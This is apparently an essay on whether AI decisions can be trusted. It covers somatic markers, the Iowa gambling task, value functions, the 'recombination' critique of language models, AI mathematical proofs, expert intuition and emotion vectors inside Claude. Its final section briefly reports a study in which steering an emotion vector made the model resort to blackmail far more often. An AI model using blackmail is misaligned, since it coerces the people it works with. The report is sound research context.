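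Damasio holds that many everyday decisions involve no feeling, because a marker can influence attention and choice without the person noticing it. Verweij, Senior and colleagues (2015), in *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, similarly report near consensus among neuroscientists that an emotion is a process that works out the value of something, and that a feeling arises only when the emotion is strong enough to notice. Damasio does assume that the decision-maker is conscious in general, but his hypothesis does not imply that good decisions require felt experience, because the markers are supposed to work whether or not the person feels them.

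### The Iowa gambling task

Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa needed a laboratory test on which their patients would fail, because the patients passed all the standard ones. They devised a card game, now called the Iowa gambling task. The player receives a loan of $2,000 in play money and sits in front of four decks that look the same. Every card pays something, but some cards also carry a penalty. The player can switch decks at any time and doesn't know that the game will end after 100 cards. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, give the payoffs for the first ten cards of each deck:

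| Deck | Gain on every card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | $100 | $150, $300, $200, $250 and $350, on cards 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 | −$250 |
| B (bad) | $100 | $1,250, on card 9 | −$250 |
| C (good) | $50 | $50 each, on cards 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10 | +$250 |
| D (good) | $50 | $250, on card 10 | +$250 |

The bad decks pay twice as much per card, so they look better until the penalties add up. Damasio reports results for 44 people without brain damage and six patients with ventromedial damage. The healthy players tried all the decks, gradually moved to the good ones and had settled on them by about halfway through. The patients kept drawing mainly from the bad decks, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more.

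The patients might have chosen badly because they found big rewards irresistible or didn't mind penalties. To test this, the researchers reversed the design, so that the penalties came up front and the rewards were unpredictable. The patients still chose badly, and Damasio concluded that they were insensitive to future consequences, good or bad.

The researchers also used electrodes on the hand to measure skin conductance, which rises slightly when arousal makes people sweat. As the game went on, healthy players began to sweat more in the few seconds before drawing from a bad deck, and this reaction grew stronger. The patients showed no such reaction before drawing, although they responded normally after losing money. In a separate experiment, patients of this kind reacted normally to loud noises but not to pictures of mutilation or social catastrophe.

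Damasio thought the sweating could be an early warning that steers players away from the bad decks, or a reaction to having already worked out which decks are bad. He preferred the first explanation, partly because players seemed to start sweating long before they reported having any idea which decks were bad. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), he and his colleagues went further and argued that unconscious biases guide people's choices before conscious knowledge does.

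### What the players knew

The claim that the bias comes first depends on how well the researchers measured what players knew. In the 1997 experiment, they stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask players what they knew and felt about the game. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, thought these questions were too vague, because people may not mention a suspicion they are unsure of. They ran the game with 40 students. Half answered the original questions, while the other half rated each deck, estimated its average result and said which deck they would choose if they had to keep to one.

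Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. Because the bad decks pay better at first, a player who draws from them early may be acting sensibly on the evidence so far. They therefore counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks with the best average results in that player's experience.

When researchers asked the more detailed questions, most players could identify one of their two best decks every time, starting at card 20. They named a good deck more reliably than they drew from one. Almost everyone who was choosing well also gave estimates that would have justified the choice. One of the few exceptions seems to have been playing at random. Maia and McClelland concluded that conscious knowledge was enough to explain good play, without assuming unconscious markers. They also pointed out that the 1997 paper's evidence for good play before any conscious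 knowledge was not statistically significant.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) noted in their reply, *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured skin conductance. According to Chiu and colleagues, Bechara's group also argued that emotion contributes to both conscious and unconscious decisions, and that the new findings therefore did not undermine the hypothesis. Maia and McClelland answered that they had meant only to show that a simpler explanation was enough, not to prove the hypothesis false.

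A player who can say that deck B is bad may still need a bodily reaction to act on that knowledge. Elliot's trouble was that he knew what to do and didn't do it. But the 1997 paper's more striking claim, that the body's signal comes before the knowledge, looks much weaker after Maia and McClelland's experiment. A possible weakness of their method is that detailed questions might prompt players to think harder, though the two groups of students did not differ significantly in how often they drew from the good decks.

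Chiu and colleagues reanalyzed the data from these 40 students and found, as neither side had predicted, that players avoided deck A but not deck B, which is just as bad in the long run but has only one penalty in ten cards. Students who answered the original questions took an average of 14 cards from deck A and 27 from deck B. They conclude that people are short-sighted and go for frequent gains, whether emotion or knowledge guides them. "Short-sighted" is a little too strong, since both groups took well over half their cards from the good decks, but healthy players with intact emotions clearly have trouble with a rare and very large loss.

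### How strong is the bodily evidence?

If markers guide choices, people who sweat more before risky draws should tend to play better. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 20 studies with a total of 1,364 healthy participants. Across 15 of the studies, the correlation between the anticipatory skin response and performance was r = .22, so differences in sweating account for about 5 percent of the differences in performance. Across eight studies, the difference in sweating between good and bad decks was smaller, at r = .10.

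Simonovic and colleagues count these results as evidence for the hypothesis but warn that publication bias may have inflated them, since journals are less likely to print studies that find no effect. The studies' results also conflict. One found that the reaction after a card mattered more than the reaction before it, and another found the opposite. Even a reliable correlation would not rule out Damasio's second reading, because players might sweat more as a result of understanding the game better.

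Wright and Rakow (2023), in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, used a simpler game. In the first of two experiments, players chose between two "money machines" that added or subtracted ten points. One machine added points half the time throughout, while the other did so 70 percent of the time for 40 rounds and then, without warning, only 30 percent of the time. Players learned to choose the better machine and partly adapted after the switch, but their skin conductance before a choice did not reliably predict whether they would choose well. The second experiment, with two switches, gave the same result. Each experiment had only 36 participants, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as those in the meta-analysis.

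Another explanation of the patients' losses depends on the switch. Wright and Rakow describe an experiment by Fellows and Farah, who reshuffled the Iowa decks so that the bad ones no longer looked good at the start. The patients then played about as well as healthy people. This suggests that their main problem is with reversal learning, which means giving up a choice that used to be rewarded. Bechara and colleagues responded that a somatic marker could be exactly what makes a healthy person stop. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because the same behaviour would fit either explanation.

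The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls also objected in 1999 to the idea that decisions go through the body at all. He argued that it would be inefficient and noisy for the brain to set off a reaction in the body and then measure it, when it could connect an option directly to its value. A more recent review, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, describes the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in producing emotion as "rather overwhelming". Damasio can reply that the as-if loop bypasses the body, but a marker that exists only as a pattern of brain activity is much closer to a stored value than to a gut feeling.

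### A learner with no body

A very simple program can learn to avoid the bad decks. It keeps one number for each deck, V, which is its running estimate of what a card from that deck is worth. After each card it updates the number for that deck:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the net result of the card, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how far the estimate moves towards the latest result. Suppose α is 0.1 and every estimate starts at zero. The first card from deck A pays $100, so the estimate rises to 0 + 0.1 × (100 − 0) = 10. The second also pays $100 and raises the estimate to 10 + 0.1 × (100 − 10) = 19. The third pays $100 but carries a $150 penalty, so r is −50 and the estimate falls to 19 + 0.1 × (−50 − 19) = 12.1.

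If the program draws ten cards from each deck, its estimates develop like this:

| Deck | After 8 cards | After 9 cards | After 10 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | 8.2 | −7.6 | −31.8 |
| B (bad) | 57.0 | −63.7 | −47.4 |
| C (good) | 17.4 | 15.6 | 14.1 |
| D (good) | 28.5 | 30.6 | 7.6 |

After eight cards the program rates deck B highest, as a person might. The $1,250 penalty then drops B to last place, and after ten cards the program rates both good decks above both bad ones.

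Suppose the program always draws from the deck with the highest estimate and breaks ties in alphabetical order. It starts with deck A and leaves after five cards, when the estimate falls below zero. It moves to deck B, leaves after nine cards and tries deck C. If the ten-card pattern repeats, the estimate for C never falls below zero, so the program stays there for the remaining 86 cards and finishes $1,900 ahead. It has drawn 14 cards from the bad decks, while the students in Maia and McClelland's experiment drew about 36 to 41.

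The program never learns about deck D, and if a good deck had opened with a heavy loss, the program might have permanently stopped drawing from it. It can also fail as the patients did. If the learning rate dropped to zero after eight cards from each deck, the estimate for B would stay at 57 and the program would keep drawing from B however much it lost. This is a crude version of the reversal-learning explanation, in which a player keeps acting on an early good impression.

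Damasio observed that players can't calculate the exact gains and losses during play. Even people with superior memory and IQ couldn't give him the figures, and he concluded that players have to sense which decks are risky. The program doesn't keep those figures either. It discards each card once it has updated the estimate, and the four numbers it keeps do what he says markers do, which is let past results guide the next choice. In this task, a learner can have the benefit of a marker without a body, and the arithmetic gives no reason to think that the program feels anything.

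The example shows only that the function doesn't logically require the feeling. It doesn't show how people perform the function, or that feeling is useless to them. The human brain may hold its estimates partly as emotional reactions, some of which a person may feel as unease. Feeling might also be how the brain makes an estimate available for planning or for explaining a choice to somebody else.

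The card game also leaves out two of the hardest parts of real decisions. Its players choose from the same four decks again and again, whereas people marry or change careers only a few times, so they have to judge a new case by its likeness to old ones. The game also supplies r in dollars, but someone who betrays a friend is given no figure for the harm. Damasio thinks bodily reactions are so important in personal and social matters because these matters are tied to reward and punishment, and so to pain and pleasure. If he is right, emotion helps to make an outcome bad for a person, as well as helping them remember that it was bad. A program would need another source for this judgment of good and bad, such as its designers' choices or measurements of people's own reactions.

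### Moral judgement after the same damage

Ventromedial damage also changes people's moral judgements. Researchers study this with dilemmas. In one, a damaged submarine doesn't have enough oxygen for the whole crew. One crew member is dying of his wounds, and the others will survive only if the captain shoots him. The utilitarian answer is to accept the killing because it saves more lives, and the deontological answer is to refuse because killing is wrong whatever the results.

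McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) explain in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* that patients with ventromedial damage give the utilitarian answer significantly more often than healthy people do. The difference appears in dilemmas where someone has to do serious harm in person to save others, but not when the harm is merely selfish. For example, the patients, like other people, say they wouldn't leave an injured hiker by the roadside to protect their leather car seats.

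A popular explanation is that people reach moral judgements by two processes, an emotional recoil from harming someone and a calculation of the results. By this account, brain damage that removes the recoil leaves only the calculation, which would explain why patients with weaker emotional reactions accepted the killing more often. McCormick and colleagues found the opposite in five men with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is essential for detailed memories. These men accepted the killing less often than 11 healthy men did, their skin conductance showed more arousal, and they said they had gone by emotional instinct.

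The ultimatum game suggests that ventromedial damage does more than reduce emotion. In this game, one player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, but Frith and Singer (2008) report in *The role of social cognition in decision making* that most people refuse less than about a third of the total because they consider it unfair. For example, a player might turn down $2 out of $10 to stop the other from keeping $8.

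Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel reported in 2007 that patients with ventromedial damage refused unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often than other people did. People usually attribute such refusals to anger, but patients with less emotion should be less angry and accept more low offers. These patients gave up money in a way that looks hot-headed, even though they look coolly calculating in the dilemmas.

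The damage may weaken patients' reactions to things they have to imagine while leaving their reactions to direct provocation intact. They have to imagine the killing in a dilemma and, in a sense, the later benefit of an extra $2, but the insult of a low offer is immediate. This would fit the card game, where patients reacted to a loss when it came but not to the prospect of one. It fits less well with their weak reactions to disturbing pictures, which they saw directly. The damage may instead leave anger intact but make it harder to control. Either way, it changes how particular emotions affect particular decisions, so "less emotion" is too simple a description.

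Some of the changes may not be emotional. In *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018) review research on people with these injuries and report that patients with ventromedial damage can also have trouble imagining scenes and recalling in detail how an extended event unfolded. A person who can't easily picture a shooting might find it easier to approve of one. These injuries can also cut connections to other parts of the brain. Many come from burst blood vessels, and the metal clips that surgeons use to stop the bleeding can rule out the scans that would show the exact extent of the damage.

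It's also hard to say which of the patients' answers are worse. In the submarine case they choose the option that saves more lives, and many philosophers would agree with them. In the ultimatum game they lose money, but someone who thinks people should stand up to unfair treatment might approve. The card game has a clear measure of success, and the patients do badly by it. In the moral cases, the studies show that the injury changes people's judgement, but calling that change a loss of good judgement requires a view about ethics.

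### Emotions as a value function

Ilya Sutskever has suggested that emotion works like a value function, a learned estimate of how well things will turn out. The running estimate V is about the simplest example, with one value for each deck. The skin-conductance results suggest a more exact version of his comparison, in which the patients still registered the reward r but had lost the use of V. They reacted when they lost money, so something like the reward signal was still reaching them. But they did not react when they were about to draw from a bad deck, even though a healthy player's low estimate for that deck should produce a reaction at that point.

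In his interview with Patel, Sutskever gave the more ordinary example of a teenager learning to drive. No teacher scores every turn of the wheel, but the teenager can tell almost at once when the driving is going badly, and so learns quickly.

Sutskever made the comparison tentatively. He said there was no great machine-learning analogy for emotion, because value functions were not prominent in how people trained models at the time. He also suggested that emotions "modulate" the human value function, which would mean that they influence the estimate rather than provide it. He was also working from memory, and attributed the brain damage of the man with the socks to "a stroke or an accident". The story sounds like a version of Elliot's, but Elliot had a tumour.

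*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* doubts that the patient lost all emotion, since it is hard to see how anyone could function without any. The research supports this doubt. Damasio describes his patients as having a reduced ability to express and feel emotion, and they still reacted to losing money. *Highlights* also suggests that the injury may have disrupted thinking. Damasio's tests of intelligence and memory are evidence against this, but later findings about imagination and reversal learning support it.

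Sutskever and his critic disagree most sharply about whether emotions are simple. Sutskever thinks they are so useful because they are simple. In his account, people inherited them mostly from earlier mammals, and their crudeness lets them work tolerably well in a huge range of situations, including ones no ancestor ever met. They also go wrong, as when hunger leads people to overeat where food is plentiful. The critic calls the belief that emotions are simple a prejudice with a long history in AI. Most people would struggle to explain the difference between shame and guilt or between envy and jealousy, and in the critic's view this shows how little they understand emotions.

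On this point the critic seems to be right about emotions in general, though Sutskever may be right about the part that matters for his comparison. Shame and guilt could lower a person's estimate of how things are going by the same amount, yet guilt tends to make people apologise and shame tends to make them hide. A single number can't capture this difference. Damasio's markers also do more than rate options, since he thinks they strengthen attention and working memory. A value function is at best a model of the good-or-bad side of emotion, which is what the card game tests.

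The critic's last objection is that nobody can clearly separate thought from emotion. A hunch that something is false could count as either. Verweij and colleagues report that many neuroscientists take a similar view, because the two are closely intertwined in the brain. This makes it difficult to say what Elliot lost, and it also creates a problem for step 1. If emotion is an ordinary part of human thought, people need it to decide well just as they need memory or attention, and the claim no longer singles out feeling.

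Elliot's brain had relied on emotional signals all his life until an injury disrupted them. His troubles show how much a human brain depends on these signals, but they are weak evidence about a machine that learned to make decisions without them. When Patel asked whether a model might pick up something like this emotional value function just by learning to predict human text, Sutskever said it could, but that this was "not 100% obvious".

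## Whether model outputs are only recombinations of learned patterns

Step 3 of the argument against trusting AI is that AI systems only recombine learned patterns. If so, predicting human text could teach a model only which words tend to follow which, not something like an emotional value function.

"Recombine" can mean several things. Suppose a language model writes a letter to a woman whose brother, a beekeeper, has died. Someone who calls the letter a recombination could be making any of four claims:

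- Copying: the model reproduced a stored letter and changed the names.
- Blending: it produced a sort of average of the condolence letters most like this one.
- Combining: it joined known parts in a new way, such as the form of a condolence letter and a fact about how a hive survives the winter.
- No contact: however new the letter is, the model has never met death, brothers or bees, so the words are not about anything for it.

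### What would count as evidence

Researchers can test for copying by comparing a model's output with existing text. Models certainly do some copying. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that long, nearly word-for-word parts of copyrighted books can be recovered from four commercial models. But step 3 is true only if models do nothing but copy, and a single correct answer that nobody had written down before would refute that.

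Blending is harder to rule out. An estate agent might price a house by averaging the prices of the three most similar houses sold nearby. If they sold for $200,000, $220,000 and $240,000, the estimate is $220,000. This works well for ordinary houses, but the estimate can never be above the most expensive example or below the cheapest. If all three houses sold for too little, the estimate will also be too low. Correct answers that lie well outside the known examples or contradict them would therefore be evidence against blending.

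The claim that model outputs only recombine learned patterns is almost impossible to refute, because every English sentence combines known words and every proof combines known rules. It is as true of Shakespeare as of a chatbot. Evidence can, however, show how closely related the combined parts were and whether the result works.

The novelty of a text has little bearing on whether its producer has contact with the world. Contact could mean a causal link, which people can test by changing the world and checking whether the output changes correctly. A model connected to a thermometer has some contact with temperature in this sense. Contact could also mean having felt the thing, which cannot be tested this way. Daily Philosophy's *Meaning Without Experience* seems to mean roughly this second sense when it attributes to AI "competence without comprehension" and holds that words get their meaning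 from bodies, relationships and stakes. But on that reading, the claim mostly repeats step 2, that AI systems have no emotions and have lived through nothing. A reason is still needed to think that felt contact makes decisions better.

### The "fault lines" argument

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) is one of the strongest recent statements of the recombination view. A model generates text by giving every token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) a probability based on the text so far, drawing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe this as a random walk on a graph, in which each token is a point, the learned probabilities govern where the walk goes next, and a conclusion is just where the walk ends. The walk tends to stay among common phrases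 and familiar ways of framing a subject. They argue that nothing in the procedure separates true continuations from false ones, only likelier from less likely.

They then divide human judgement into seven stages and argue that models have only a substitute at each stage:

| Fault line | What people use | What models use, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Perception and social contact | Text |
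| Parsing | A grasp of the whole situation | Text cut into tokens |
| Experience | Remembered events, intuitive physics and psychology, learned concepts | Statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Emotions, goals and values | Calculation that reduces prediction error |
| Causality | Causal models and "what if" reasoning | Correlations |
| Metacognition | A sense of their own uncertainty, and the option of not judging | An answer every time |
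| Value | Personal values, identity and real stakes | The probability of the next token |

The last row matters most for trust. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that people's judgements express "who they are and what they care about", and that people can lose a relationship or a livelihood over a mistake. A model's judgement is only a prediction about words, and the model loses nothing when it is wrong. They don't think reinforcement learning changes this, because it trains a model to behave as if it had preferences without giving it any.

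The graph description is accurate, but it doesn't limit how the model calculates the probabilities. A model that completes "38 × 47 =" with 1,786 may have stored the answer, or it may multiply the numbers internally. The description is the same in both cases because the model draws a token from P. One could also describe a woman typing an email by the probability of each next word given what she has typed, and it wouldn't follow that she isn't thinking. To find out whether a model evaluates anything, researchers have to examine the calculation that produces P, as Anthropic has done for emotion concepts.

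The claim about metacognition also seems too strong. A model must always produce some output, but the output can be "I don't know". Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that such phrases are only language and don't reflect any internal confidence signal. But people can check whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a model gives 90 percent confidence for each of a thousand answers and about 900 are right, its statements of confidence are useful, whatever produces them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves recommend more tests of how systems handle uncertainty.

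They call the resulting condition "Epistemia", in which plausible language takes the place of weighing evidence, and people feel they know something without having judged it. They say it persists even when the answers are accurate, which brings them close to the view that machine decisions don't merit trust even when they are good. But a patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis hasn't weighed the evidence either. She relies on the doctor having done so. The complaint against machines therefore depends on the disputed claim that they don't weigh evidence at all.

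### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he uses "reckoning" for the manipulation of representations that a system receives as input, whether by early AI programs, which followed explicit logic, or by modern neural networks. Judgement, in his sense, is a seasoned capacity for open-minded deliberation, and it requires a system to treat the world, rather than its own picture of the world, as the authority.

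Smith imagines seeing his coffee cup leap two inches into the air. He wouldn't believe it, because he knows that cups don't do this. He would suspect that he had blinked, that somebody had jostled the desk or that an earthquake had begun. He adds that a system with judgement must be vulnerable to real threats and must care about what it is thinking about, or "give a damn", a phrase he takes from the philosopher John Haugeland.

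In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) applies Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgement to language models. She counts winning gold medals in mathematics competitions, writing complex computer code and even conversing fluently as reckoning. In her view, models get "the world on a silver platter" because the people who wrote their training text had already done the hard work of dividing the world into objects and concepts. She shares Smith's fear that people will rely on reckoning systems in situations that call for judgement.

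Smith's account requires a system both to defer to reality and to care about it, but a system could do the first without the second. An observer can test for deference by giving a system misleading evidence and watching whether it notices. The coffee cup illustrates deference well, but Smith doesn't need to care about the cup to doubt his eyes. He needs to know how cups behave and to check what he sees against what he knows. A warehouse robot does this crudely when it ignores one sensor that contradicts three others.

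Smith gives less support for the requirement that a system have something at stake. A stake in the outcome could make a decision-maker more careful, but it can also bias the decision, which is why judges step aside from cases that involve their own families. Smith is also describing people "at their best". Many human decisions fall short of that standard, so comparing an ideal human judge with an ordinary machine would be unfair.

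### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of the claims that models only copy or blend what they have learned, because a proof is either valid or invalid. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the best-known open questions in theoretical computer science.

The conjecture concerns puzzles made of many simple equations. Each equation fixes the difference between two unknown numbers, as in x₁ − x₂ = 3, and the arithmetic wraps round like the hours on a clock. Suppose some choice of numbers satisfies 99 percent of the equations. According to the conjecture, if the clock has enough hours, even finding a choice that satisfies 1 percent is NP-hard. This means a fast method for finding one would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that most researchers believe have none.

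The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes messages that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, sent him on the night of the release. She had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She complained that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and that many of its citations were irrelevant. But she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing out a solution with so much redundancy that a checker can test it by reading only a few places. She said the new code was neither the "long code" nor the "short code" that specialists already had.

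Copying can't explain the result, because there was no known proof to copy. *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a friend texted Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the Unique Games conjecture, to ask whether he was close to settling it. Minzer first thought the question was a joke, but then he received more messages with rumours that OpenAI had a proof. As the rumours spread, three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own.

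Blending earlier attempts is little better, since an average of failed attempts is likely to fail too. A clearer case is a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. It implies that, for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, quantum computers have no enormous advantage in how much of the input they must read. In 2019 Aaronson blogged about an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong. An AI system later proved the conjecture, as he describes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). If a model aimed only at text that sounds right, another convincing but wrong proof would have served just as well. Quanta Magazine also reports that an AI discovered a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist, so the nearest example in the literature suggested the wrong answer.

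If a proof has 1,000 steps and each plausible-looking step independently has a 99 percent chance of being valid, the chance that the whole proof is valid is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. At 99.8 percent per step, it rises to about 1 in 7. OpenAI's model solved roughly a tenth of the 4,000 or so problems it attempted, with about three hours of computing on each. Real proofs vary in length and their errors aren't independent, but a system with this record must either make very few mistakes or find and repair many of them. In mathematics, at least, what is likely and what is valid now nearly coincide, which counts against the argument by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that larger models get better at the first without getting better at the second.

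Model outputs can still be described as recombinations of learned patterns, but that description is now a much weaker objection to them. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a question that Paul Erdős raised in 1946, about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the model used powerful results from algebraic number theory to build sets of points in which it grows as n to the power 1 + ε, where ε is about 10⁻³⁸. Even this tiny excess was enough to refute the conjecture. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the power to about 1.014. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the model's result innovative for bringing in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics.

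Even the strange new code resembled a familiar one. Within about three weeks, Moshkovitz had studied the proof closely with colleagues and an AI model. In a talk abstract that appears in Aaronson (2026), *Podcast about the Topic*, she describes the innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is a standard tool in her field. So the proof can be both a new construction and a combination of known parts, as most human proofs are. If this counts as "only" recombination, so does nearly all of what mathematicians do.

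Smith's distinction also still holds, since he had already classed programs that prove theorems as reckoning. The proofs show that reckoning can be inventive. But they are little evidence of contact with the world, because a model can reach numbers and codes, though perhaps not grief, through text and calculation alone.

The proofs also show that people can have good reason to trust a result before anyone understands it. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the 372 results so far. Mathematicians still had excellent grounds for believing the conjecture because Lean had checked the proof, and they didn't have to settle whether the model understood anything.

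### Where nothing can check the answer

If a woman has to decide whether to tell her dying father that his son is in prison, no program can check her reasons and certify the right answer. The mathematical results show why the lack of a checker matters, because even a very capable model makes mistakes that one would catch. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, relays OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", and one of those results, on a famous problem called the Hodge conjecture, turned out to contain a sign error.

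A deeper difference is that mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof before anyone has found one, while people who disagree about the dying father may also disagree about what would make an answer correct. One may care most about honesty and another about a peaceful death. Mathematicians would also welcome a valid proof by a method nobody had thought of, but most people would be suspicious of a moral verdict that nobody had ever reached.

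People can check moral judgements in some ways. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite research in which models' answers ruled out harassing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse but allowed torturing a woman for the same purpose. A reader can see that something is wrong with those answers without a complete theory of ethics. People can also check the facts on which a judgement depends, such as whether the father is well enough to follow the news. But these checks catch only some errors, since an adviser's judgements could be consistent and still cruel.

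Smith has a good example of why no list of rules could be enough. A child left in charge of a younger one allows a catastrophe and protests, "But I did everything you said!" Nobody can spell out in advance everything that matters in looking after a child. A language model doesn't depend on such a list, since it has learned from a vast number of examples, but nobody can write a complete test of whether it has learned the right thing.

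The proofs therefore refute the popular inference that a system built to predict tokens cannot produce anything better than plausible text. They provide no direct evidence that such a system makes good judgements about values. A defender of step 3 could make the narrower, more plausible claim that on questions of value a model can draw only on what people have written and which answers they approved. Still, children learn much of their morality from what others say and approve of, although they also know what it is like to be hit.

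### Expert intuition as pattern recognition

People sometimes dismiss a model's judgement as merely "associative", meaning that a familiar-looking case calls up a familiar response. Psychologists describe expert human intuition in much the same terms. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) examined when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Klein had studied firefighters whose intuition was impressively good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". On this view, a cue in the situation brings up information from the expert's memory, and that information supplies the answer.

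Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests showed it. At first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular cases and identified the signs the nurses were using. Some of these signs weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that intuition becomes dependable only when the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the person has a good opportunity to learn them, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Firefighting is fairly regular, but the price of an individual stock is close to unpredictable because useful public information will already have affected it. Feedback can also mislead. Early in the 20th century, one physician often had hunches about which patients were about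 to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches came true.

The role of feeling in intuition is uncertain. *Intuition in chess* cites a list of five features of expert intuition that includes the presence of emotions, and in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defines intuition as a feeling that comes from long experience. The nurse may well become aware of a recognized pattern through a feeling of alarm, much as Damasio's somatic markers are supposed to work. But Kahneman and Klein warn that feeling sure of a judgment is an unreliable sign that it is correct. As a young man, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure that he could predict their performance. His assessments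 proved almost worthless, yet he still felt just as strongly that he knew each candidate.

A formula derived from a person's judgments can be more accurate than that person. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg gave 29 clinicians the personality test profiles of patients and asked whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then worked out a formula that weighted the test's 11 scales as that clinician seemed to. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but they weighted the scales the same way every time, while the clinicians were inconsistent. The task was narrow, and such a formula would be no use with a patient whose problem the test didn't measure. But the result shows that relying only on learned patterns is a poor reason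 to expect a machine to make worse decisions than a person.

Whether a language model's associations can be relied on depends largely on the same conditions. Pre-training gives it an enormous amount of practice, and *The neural circuitry of expertise* suggests that people can also learn to recognise patterns from exposure alone, without rewards. The quality of the feedback varies much more between tasks.

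Repairing computer programs meets both conditions fairly well. A programming language follows fixed rules, so the same mistake has the same effect each time. When the model changes a program during training, automatic tests can show within seconds whether the change worked, and the model can make far more attempts than any programmer could in a lifetime. But the feedback doesn't reveal errors that the tests don't check for. If no test covers leap years, the model may learn to write calendar programs that fail on February 29.

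Advising a man on whether to leave his wife meets neither condition well. Marriages differ in ways that a short description leaves out, the results take years to appear, and nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out. The model usually gets no information about the outcome. Its training feedback comes mainly from people's preferences between answers, which can reward advice for sounding wise. Like the confirmation received by the physician with the unwashed hands, this feedback has little to do with whether the advice is right.

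A human adviser has much the same difficulty. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau which found that experienced clinical psychologists, psychiatrists and court judges performed poorly. People in these professions make decisions about others' lives and often learn little about the results. A marriage counsellor who has been divorced may know what the man stands to lose, which could help her ask him better questions, but it wouldn't tell her whether he will be happier in five years.

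## Emotion representations inside language models

Part of a language model's calculation might function as an emotion, though Quattrociocchi and colleagues think it does not. In April 2026, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model when they studied it, has patterns of activity that correspond to emotion concepts. When they strengthened or weakened these patterns, the model made different choices, and in one test it used blackmail far more often.

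### How to find an emotion vector

When a language model processes a passage, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called its activity, for every word or piece of a word. A vector is a list of the same length that researchers can treat as a direction in which the activity may move. An emotion vector is the direction associated with one emotion concept, so the activity should lie further along the "desperate" vector when the text is about somebody desperate.

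Anthropic's researchers found the vectors in five steps:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. For each word, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character has that emotion. This made 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 altogether.
3. They fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activity over all the stories for one emotion. They skipped the opening of each story, where the emotion might not yet be clear.
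4. They subtracted the average activity for all the emotions, which removed whatever the stories had in common.
5. They recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral text, found the patterns that explained half of its variation, and removed those patterns from the vectors.

Suppose the activity were only three numbers. If the average for the "desperate" stories is (6, 2, 9) and the average for all emotions is (5, 2, 4), the difference is (1, 0, 5). If the first number varies a lot across neutral text and the others barely change, step 5 sets the first number to zero, leaving (0, 0, 5).

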